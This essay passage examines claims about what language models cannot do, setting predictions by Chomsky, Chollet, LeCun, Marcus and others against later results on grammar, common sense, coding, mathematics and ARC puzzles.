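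Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed an AI model, Claude Opus, as an author. He pointed out that some of the puzzles were too long to write out. The Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs needs 32,767 moves, and a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens for each. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people share a small boat, had no solution, and the researchers had marked the models as failing them. When Lawsen asked models for a short program to print the Hanoi moves, they could write one.

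The scoring also made a small error rate look like a sudden collapse, because one wrong move anywhere meant failure. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, it completes the whole puzzle with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1).

A model that gets each move of the Tower of Hanoi right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, has a 97% chance of solving the puzzle without an error with five discs, 36% with ten and practically zero with fifteen. A person who knew the method but had no paper or discs would probably also make a mistake somewhere in the 1,023 moves that ten discs require.

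These replies don't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce the 31 moves for a five-disc Tower of Hanoi but failed a solvable river crossing that takes only 11. The Apple researchers suspected that the model did better on the Tower of Hanoi because that puzzle is more common in training text, which is what a sceptic would expect. A replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), partly supported both sides. Models still struggled at around eight discs when they could work in small stages, so the output limit wasn't the only problem. But they could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when tested only on solvable ones.

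Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used language models to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. For each move, their system called a model several times and chose between the answers by vote. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so this isn't evidence that a model would have found them. It does show that the earlier collapse wasn't a limit on what systems built from language models can do.

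### Correct definitions, wrong examples

When a student correctly defines a haiku, a teacher usually assumes that the student could also recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption is safe only because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, which a few well-chosen questions can rule out. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, it could answer those questions correctly without understanding the concept. The paper calls this false appearance of understanding a potemkin, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

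"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" opens with an example in which GPT-4o explains that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines. It then fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and afterwards correctly says that it doesn't. Across 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, seven models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. For concepts they had defined correctly, their failure rates were 55% for classifying examples and 40% each for producing and editing them.

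The paper scales its classification error rate so that guessing would count as 100%. Guessing between two options is wrong half the time, so 55% on this scale means only about 27% of answers were wrong. That is still a lot for a model that can define the concept, though people taking exams in logic or grammar also define concepts better than they apply them. The paper's argument about the questions is stronger than its numbers, because exams for people rely on knowledge of how people go wrong, and nobody has comparable knowledge about models.

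More capable models still use shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that models reached correct answers on difficult science benchmarks through invalid shortcuts that bypassed the reasoning being tested, much as a physics student might pick the formula whose units come out right. Countermeasures modelled on how experts prevent this lowered frontier models' scores, by amounts that varied between models. These shortcuts are much more sophisticated than looking for "not", and a model that can find them probably knows a fair amount of science. But its score overstates how well it can do the reasoning the questions were meant to require.

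### Languages that nobody has written

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) set out to refute the sceptics with a test of this kind. They described invented languages to models in English and asked for text in those languages, without giving any examples. The rules called for features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so familiar patterns would usually lead a model away from the right output. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama (the only base model), and Qwen with its reasoning mode on and off, and collected 50 outputs per rule from each of these five setups.

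One possible objection is that models just repeat unusual strings from the prompt. To test this, Zimmerman and colleagues asked for an ordinary English story, then an English story with a list of rare letter pairs in the prompt, and finally a story in a language built from those pairs. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the story that were on the list, after the researchers removed surrounding text such as explanations.

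| | Ordinary story | English story, list in prompt | Story in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Seeing the list had a small effect, far smaller than that of being told to use it. The prompts also differed in other ways, but repetition seems unlikely to explain a gap this large. Llama, however, used hardly any of the pairs even when told to, and its invented-language stories did not differ reliably from the English ones it wrote with the list in the prompt.

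Another rule required models to add an irrelevant second verb to every verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". Verbs that occur together in English usually have related meanings. When the instructions added that the extra verb should be unrelated to the first, models chose less similar pairs in all five settings, though in some they were poor at adding the ending. A model that only continued familiar patterns would not be expected to make that change.

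The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages, which required applying about 15 rules at once. In the first language, for example, "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future, so copying an ending changes the tense. All five settings came closer to the correct translation than random strings did. This is a weak test, because a model could pass it by copying pieces of the prompt that also occur in the answer.

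Copying could not help in a second translation task, because the answers consisted mostly of numbers and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. With reasoning on, Qwen's typical similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some of its translations matched the answer exactly. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, while OLMo and Llama scored zero. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. The exact matches are the best evidence in the study because neither copying nor recall can easily explain them.

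Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the strong form of the stochastic parrot claim is false. They define it as the view that superficial regularities, such as which symbols tend to occur together, can explain everything a model does. The evidence supports their conclusion for the better models. They extend it to base models too, but that is much less secure because Llama was the weakest of the five models and failed the task that best excluded copying. The study looked only at outputs, so it can't show what representation Qwen used. The researchers say they haven't demonstrated reasoning or human-like understanding.

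The results also offer the sceptics some support. Models did worst when the output contained no ordinary English. Writing a story from rare letter pairs involves one main rule and the double-verb tasks involve two or three, but most models did worse on the story. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that models learn functions such as marking tense together with the familiar forms that express them, and struggle to separate the two. The study also does not weaken Bender and Koller's original argument, because its tasks involve only text.

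## Predicted limits on grammar and common sense

Some critics have made claims about what no statistical system could do, and a few of these claims are precise enough to check. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the best-known one, about grammar, in 1957, long before anyone had built a neural language model.

### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

Chomsky compared two strings of words:

1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
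2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, but English speakers can tell that only the first is grammatical. Chomsky assumed that neither sentence, nor any part of one, had ever occurred in English. He concluded that "any statistical model for grammaticalness" would rule out both for the same reason. If so, knowing grammar can't be the same as knowing what is probable.

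This is true of a simple table of counts, like the one that gave "chinese to" a probability of zero. But as Pereira (2000) pointed out in *Formal grammar and information theory*, Chomsky had tacitly assumed that a statistical model must give zero probability to anything it hasn't seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good had already found a way to reserve some probability for unseen events, which Good published in 1953.

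Pereira tested the claim with a very simple model trained on newspaper text. It predicts each word y from the word x before it, by way of 16 classes that the model works out for itself:

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) P(y | c),

where the sum runs over the classes c. "Green" may never have followed "colorless" in the newspapers, but words that behave like "green" had often followed words that behave like "colorless". The model is also small. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table of word pairs has 100 million cells, while this model needs only 2 × 16 × 10,000 = 320,000 numbers. It made Chomsky's first string about 200,000 times as probable as the second.

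Jon Sprouse and colleagues found a smaller difference, a factor of about 38, using the probabilities of three-word sequences. They concede that Chomsky's argument fails for this pair.

Neither calculation shows that being grammatical is the same as being probable. People write "could of" so often that it is more probable than many correct phrases. Pereira's comparison avoids this problem because the two strings contain the same words, so only word order can make their probabilities differ.

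According to *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025), Chomsky later explained, in 1969, that his model of probability stood for "a narrowly Humean theory of language acquisition", which he attributed to the philosopher W. V. Quine. He objected that such a theory didn't explain how a learner gets from the sentences it has heard to new ones. Language models do generalise to new sentences, so on this reading his criticism doesn't apply to them. This is a fair defence of his broader point, but the phrase "any statistical model" was still too broad.

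### What data can teach and how children learn

A harder test of grammar is whether a model follows the structure of a sentence or just the order of its words, for example when it chooses the verb after "The keys to the cabinet". Language models usually choose correctly, but they could have learned to do so from similar sentences in their training text. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues that ruled out that explanation. The models were trained only on text in which the subject and verb were next to each other, yet they still made the verb agree in new sentences where many words came between the two.

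Results like this count against the claim that nobody could learn grammar from data alone. Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument is a separate claim about how children learn grammar. What a child hears fits many possible grammars, and the right one isn't obviously the simplest. Children still learn it without being corrected and without making the mistakes the other grammars would cause. Chomsky infers that they are born with constraints specific to language.

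ChatGPT can't refute this argument, because it learned from vastly more words than any child hears, and from text instead of speech. Small models trained on more realistic amounts of language are better evidence. Pereira accepted that any learner needs some restrictions to generalise from limited data, but saw no reason why these had to be specific to language. He also cited evidence that sentences children supposedly never hear are fairly common.

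Some evidence on grammar counts against the models. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues tested o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. It did badly at rating how acceptable sentences were and at explaining why. It also failed on sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", which fool people too because they sound fine until one tries to work out what they mean. The tests cannot establish the title's claim, since a model that is poor at judging sentences may still be good at producing them, as most people are.

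### The 2023 essay and "impossible languages"

Chomsky returned to the subject in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), published in the New York Times a few months after ChatGPT's release. He and his co-writers wrote that such programs "may well predict, incorrectly" that "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that John won't talk to anyone. The correct reading is that there is no point in talking to him. They reasoned that because "John ate" means that John ate something or other, a program might conclude by analogy that "too stubborn to talk to" means too stubborn to talk to someone or other.

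In *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, a user tested this prediction by asking ChatGPT what the sentence meant. It correctly replied that John was unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions. This was one answer from one chatbot, and the essay's "may well" allowed for some correct answers. Chomsky had also been using the example since the 1980s, so the training text could easily have included linguists' explanations of it.

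The essay's more important claim was that these programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Linguists think some rules never occur in human languages, such as putting a marker exactly four words after the verb. People can follow a rule like this as a puzzle, but brain-imaging studies suggest they don't process it as they process language. Chomsky argues that a system that learns every rule equally easily can't explain why human languages have the rules they do. In a podcast interview the same year, he said this property of language models "can't be modified".

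The only experiment the essay cited, by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers in 2020, used an older type of network. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on altered versions of it. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Throughout training, the models had the lowest perplexity on English. They had the highest on English with the words of each sentence in random order. Perplexity on reversed sentences was much closer to that on English, and on languages in which the verb's marker appeared four places late, it was only slightly higher than on English.

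On closer analysis, the models were better at predicting a marker that came straight after the verb than one that came later. Kallini and colleagues think this is because GPT-2 favours patterns among nearby words, which are common in human languages, rather than because it has built-in grammar.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025) reply in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the languages GPT-2 had trouble learning are hard for any learner. A random order leaves no structure to learn. Another difficult language used a different fixed scramble for each sentence length, so learning it amounts to learning many languages at once. They seem right about random order, because shuffling destroys information. But a reversed sentence can be reversed back with nothing lost, so a perfect predictor would do equally well on English and reversed English. The useful comparisons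 are therefore between English and versions of it that a simple rule can turn back into English.

The results of those comparisons conflict. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Ziv, Lan and Chemla trained GPT-2 on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on altered versions of them, for example with the first and third words swapped or the whole sentence reversed. In most cases GPT-2 learned the altered version as easily as the original, and sometimes more easily. Its scores varied much more between real languages than between a language and its altered versions. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that GPT-2 had a "soft preference" for real languages but didn't completely separate them from the impossible ones. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 did far worse on reversed text than on normal text, but the experiment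 had only one training run for each language.

Models do not, in general, learn possible and impossible languages with "equal facility", but they come close for several of the rules that linguists consider impossible. The two sides still disagree. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) repeats that models can't distinguish the two kinds of language, while *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes refining models until they distinguish them better. It is hard to say what would settle the disagreement because linguists have no solid theory of which grammars are impossible for people, as *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) points out.

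This dispute matters a great deal for whether language models can explain how people acquire language, but much less for whether a model understands English. A person who could also learn to speak English backwards would still understand ordinary English just as well.

### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2012, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed a test of common sense to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They named it after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had published a similar example in 1972. One of their questions was:

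"The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big."

A program has to work out that "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase instead. The test uses one sentence from each such pair, chosen at random, so a program that always picks the first noun, or the nearest one, will be right only half the time.

The designers also tried to exclude clues from word associations. They rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" because a program could learn from a large body of text that "pregnant" goes with "women" and not with "pills". For a similar reason, they replaced the racing car with a delivery truck in a sentence about a racing car overtaking a school bus. They wanted the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning access to a huge amount of text would probably not help much. In Winograd's own example, councillors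 refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared or advocated violence, and the choice of verb determines which group "they" refers to. The designers thought it "wildly implausible" that the verb's statistical properties could flip the answer.

The strongest form of their claim was that anything that passed the test would almost certainly be thinking. They preferred the weaker claim that it would be doing something we would call thinking in a person. They expected success to come from programs with explicitly stored knowledge about space, time and emotions. If statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it", though they also said that using statistics alone would go against the spirit of the test.

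*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that at the challenge's only competition, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun questions, where guessing would have got about half right. In May 2019 a language model with further training on similar sentences reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%, compared with around 95% for people.

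Part of this success came from flaws in the test. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by simple association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired. A program can choose the roof because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%. A bigger concern is that the questions had been online since 2011, and hundreds of articles had quoted the trophy sentence. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for test questions appearing in the training text, loose scoring and leftover clues, the scores of existing models dropped significantly.

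Two of the test's original designers, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped write the 2022 paper. They concluded that the test was natural for people and easy to mark, but not an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed a machine would have to solve the questions the way people do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that clever engineers would beat the test "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever", and the paper says he was right.

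That last step goes beyond the evidence, because the flaws show only that a model can score well without common sense, not that these models had none. Kocijan and colleagues also noted that Elazar's analysis covered models trained specifically for the task, not later ones that did well without such training. They doubted that any large set of short questions could test common sense, and suggested asking systems to carry out new tasks from verbal instructions, which people now routinely ask chatbots to do.

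### Juice, stairs and a moving table

Kocijan and colleagues also cited the models' often absurd answers to everyday questions as a reason to doubt that they had common sense. Two of them, Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus, had published a collection of such answers in August 2020. In one example, a thirsty person with a bad cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 had learned how words relate to one another but not how the world works. They said more data would make such systems more fluent but not trustworthy.

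GPT-3's answer about the juice shows that it was a bad source of advice on the subject, but not necessarily that it had no information about what is poisonous. GPT-3 was a base model, and when a story dwells on a strange drink and a character who can't smell it, poison is a reasonable guess about what comes next.

In 2022 the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. It answered yes twice, no once, and "That depends. Do you have a TV?" once. Smith attributed these answers to such programs not knowing what any of the words mean. Some of the variation came from the random choice of tokens, and GPT-3 had no instructions telling it to act as an assistant. But a reliable source of advice shouldn't say yes even once. Smith soon reported that GPT-3 had started answering the question sensibly, and suspected that OpenAI's contractors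 had corrected it by hand.

Smith and Marcus were mostly describing the systems of their time, but Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a prediction about future ones in a podcast interview in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

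GPT-4, released in March 2023, could answer the question. Nearly all of its original training text dated from before September 2021, so it probably didn't learn the answer from people discussing LeCun's remark, though its post-training data might have included the answer. Even if LeCun was right that nobody had written the fact down, people do write about waiters carrying drinks on trays and cups sliding off tipped trays. A model can infer from many such descriptions what usually happens to objects resting on other objects, much as a program can infer from umbrella counts that there are two kinds of day.

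Current chatbots get all of these questions right. This is weak evidence of common sense, because the questions and their correct answers have been on the web for years. New questions of the same kind are a better test, and chatbots now usually answer those correctly too. LeCun still thinks text is too poor a source for learning how the physical world behaves, and he works on systems that learn from video.

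## Predicted limits on programming, mathematics and new puzzles

Some of the clearest predictions about the limits of neural networks concern programs and mathematical proofs, which leave readers much less room to supply the meaning themselves. A generous reader can make sense of a chatbot's vague answer about a moving table, as the islander did with the octopus's reply about her catapult, but a program with a mistake in it crashes or prints the wrong result.

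### Programming

François Chollet, a Google engineer who had created a popular neural network library, argued in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017) that nobody could train a deep-learning model to read a description of a software product and produce the code, even with millions of descriptions paired with the code engineers had written for them. He thought that programming required reasoning, and that such models could not reason "no matter how much data you throw at them".

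Four years later OpenAI introduced Codex, a GPT model with further training on public code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Mark Chen and colleagues tested it on 164 short problems that each described what a function should do. They wrote the problems by hand because public code already contained solutions to many existing ones, and they checked the answers with unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex produced at least one working program for 70.2% of them. But each extra step in a description cut its success rate by a factor of two or three. Codex could evidently write correct functions for new problems, though a product requires much more than a function of a few lines.

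METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress since then by how long tasks take people. It times skilled programmers on a set of tasks and fits a curve to each model's results,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is the time a person needs and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. So h, the model's time horizon, is the length of task that it completes half the time.

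*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives GPT-3.5 a time horizon of about 30 seconds. METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the best model of March 2025 at a little under an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which is about five doublings in 20 months. The systems behind these figures are agents, language models with reasoning training that can run their code, read the error messages and try again, so they have far more than form to learn from.

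Forecasters who expected fast progress have also struggled to predict its pace. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by March, and Cotra called her prediction much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure is far closer to her first prediction. This comparison is rough, because METR has changed its tasks and its estimates for long ones are very uncertain (the range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was further off when he said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, this was nowhere near true of the software industry.

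Cotra also mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, and the training text contains other people's compilers, so recall may have helped a good deal. Still, writing a compiler means turning a product description into a codebase, which was Chollet's example. Chollet could reply that he meant a model that does this in a single step, whereas an agent tests and revises its work. That is a fair defence of his example, but not of his broader claim that programming was out of reach for deep learning.

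METR's tasks are self-contained, so an hour spent on one isn't equivalent to an hour of somebody's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in two hours. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and says the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. This means some of the early growth in time horizons was easier than it looked. But difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes, so this doesn't explain the growth from under an hour to 27 hours.

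Figures from real work are much lower. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take its staff two to four hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That suggests a time horizon of about three hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do. The charts do seem a poor guide to ordinary jobs, though OpenAI's figure rose from 23% in March. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for staff. Models also do worse when no program can mark the answer. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains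 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### From school competitions to research problems

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the MATH benchmark in March 2021. It contains 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best model scored 6.9%. They calculated that if the trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 weights to reach 40%, so they thought progress would require new algorithms rather than bigger networks.

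That August, Jacob Steinhardt, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, commissioned forecasts from people with good forecasting records. They expected a score of 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 figure was so high. In June 2022, Google's Minerva scored 50.3%.

Minerva was a language model with 540 billion weights, further trained on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It had no calculator, and it scored 33.6% with one attempt per problem. The higher score came from generating many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer. Only the final answer counted, so some solutions with faulty reasoning were marked correct.

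The International Mathematical Olympiad is a harder test because it requires proofs and uses new problems every year. There are six problems worth seven points each. In February 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* gives the scores since then:

| Year | Score out of 42 | System |
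|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, specialised theorem provers |
| 2025 | 35 | Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model, both working in ordinary language |
| 2026 | 42 | GPT-5.6 and other general reasoning models |

In 2024, people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and one solution took three days. The 2025 models read the problems in English, worked within the contest's time limits, and scored high enough for gold.

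In *Proof or Bluff?* (March 2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues tested reasoning models on the six problems of that year's United States Mathematical Olympiad, within hours of the problems' release. Models that were good at producing final answers wrote very bad proofs, and none of those tested in the first round scored above 5%. This was strong evidence that those models had learned to guess answers without being able to reason, but the gold medals came only four months later.

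FrontierMath, a collection of much harder problems commissioned by Epoch AI, appeared in November 2024. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, said that its hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems on which the best model at the time scored about 5%. GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, scored 97.6% in September 2026. The problems have definite answers that a computer can check, so a model doesn't have to write a convincing proof.

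### Problems whose solutions nobody had written down

Contamination is less of a worry with problems thought to be unsolved, but it can still happen. In late 2025, OpenAI researchers said that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that it had instead found overlooked solutions on the web. Soon afterwards, Harmonic's system Aristotle proved one of Erdős's problems by itself, but in an easier version that Erdős had stated by mistake. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the problems, said this wasn't an example of AI solving a really difficult or important open problem, which was correct as of November 2025.

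Such an example came in May 2026 and concerned a question from 1946, when Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n, staying below n^(1+ε) for any ε > 0 once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI reasoning model found arrangements that exceed this limit. Nine outside mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, checked the construction and wrote it up. The literature mostly treated the conjecture as likely to be true, so a model that followed the prevailing opinion would have tried to prove it.

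The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, makes it easier to see why recall can't explain results like these. It is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such rule is

F(x, y) = (x + y², y),

which turns (1, 2) into (5, 2). The rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches a small area around each point. Here it is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 everywhere, so the rule doesn't stretch areas at all. It is also easy to reverse, because subtracting the square of the second number from the first turns (5, 2) back into (1, 2). Keller's conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another rule of this kind reverses the first.

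Refuting the conjecture requires finding a rule that has a constant determinant but turns two different inputs into the same output. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, did this with Claude Fable 5. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by routinely calculating the determinant and the two outputs. If one had been in the training text, somebody would almost certainly have checked it, and the problem wouldn't have stayed open for 87 years. Claude could have learned many methods and failed attempts from text, but its contribution must have included combining or extending these in a way that nobody had recorded.

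In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. On 6 October it published 722 more manuscripts. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a single sign error, The Indian Express reports. A computer had checked about 42% of the main results in the rest. One of the October results was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times for its article *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime.

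Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 is about the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and extends to nearly all complex numbers s. Apart from some well-understood cases at −2, −4, −6 and so on, Riemann supposed that ζ(s) equals zero only when the real part of s is ½. This would tell mathematicians a lot about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic had asked Claude for a proof earlier in 2026, and Anthropic says that it failed but came up with a different new result about the zeta function. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof that he had developed with an internal version of Claude.

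Weeks earlier, Tao had suggested that people and AI together might manage this by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that expert forecasters had put the chance of anyone solving another Millennium Problem by the end of 2026 at 10%.

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It was 17 million lines long, probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent programs and Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo checked it within a day. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since cut it to 76,000 lines.

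In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Tao raised the problem that AI-written arguments look convincing whether or not they are right. Lean addresses that problem, but it doesn't show who or what deserves the credit. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and chose which approaches to pursue. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, by Alpöge's account, Claude suggested how long to make a chain of constructions on which the argument relies and "far outpaced" him near the end. Because the result came from a mathematician, a language model and a proof checker together, it isn't evidence that Claude would have found the proof alone.

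In May 2022 Gary Marcus listed five things that he thought no AI would be able to do in 2029. One was to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a program such as Lean can verify. When Thomas Hales did this for his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, it took around 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Claude did it for a simplified version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Marcus wrote "arbitrary", so a single proof doesn't settle whether he was right, but Hales now calls such translation a practical reality. Marcus also listed writing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language, and it's less clear that any system does that reliably.

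Sceptics can still point out that, in Epoch AI's data on whether AI progress has sped up, the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can mark answers automatically and train on the results. This training explains how the models became so good at these subjects and is a reason not to expect the same elsewhere, but the proofs are still new. A more interesting doubt is whether models can invent new concepts or only search among combinations of existing ones. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection. Mathematicians have not yet worked out whether this proof contains either.

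### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet thinks language models learn a huge number of small programs from text, such as how to solve a certain kind of equation or imitate a certain poet. A prompt retrieves one of these programs, or something between several of them, which he calls interpolation. This lets a model solve new instances of a familiar problem as well as repeat what it has read. But if a problem needs a program unlike any the model has stored, he expects the model to fail, however much it has read.

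*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced his test for this, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, since enough practice or stored knowledge can produce skill at almost anything. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains green loops, and in the second grid the area inside every closed loop has turned yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept the final test puzzles secret. The puzzles require only what small children know, such as how to count and that objects persist, so having read more should help little.

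For years the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored zero on the puzzles and GPT-4o about 5%, although most people find many of them easy. In June 2024, when Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered a million dollars in prizes, Ryan Greenblatt raised GPT-4o's score to 50% on a public set of puzzles. He had it write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that worked on the examples. Chollet had expected a method like this to work, because the search through programs supplies the adaptation he thinks language models lack.

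In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on secret puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 170 times as much computation. It had trained on most of the public practice puzzles but not on the secret ones. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He suggested that it does this by searching through possible chains of reasoning, and that this search overcomes a limit that still applies to models that answer immediately.

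That fits what Chollet had said all along, that language models would need some kind of search, though it can look as if he changed his claim to fit the result. The models that answered at once did keep scoring near the bottom. But o3 was a language model that had learned to write out long reasoning, and OpenAI hadn't attached a separate search program. If interpolating token by token can add up to a search, the limit comes from how the model is trained and used, which is much less of an obstacle than Chollet had made it seem.

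ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules or change them according to context. The organisers included only puzzles that at least two people had solved. The public version of o3 scored 3%, and in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. Developers now clearly prepare for the test. In 2025 the organisers noticed a Gemini model using ARC's code numbers for the colours, though the prompt hadn't mentioned colours. Familiarity with the format wouldn't reveal the rule of a secret puzzle, but fewer rules might be new to a model that had practised on thousands of similar puzzles.

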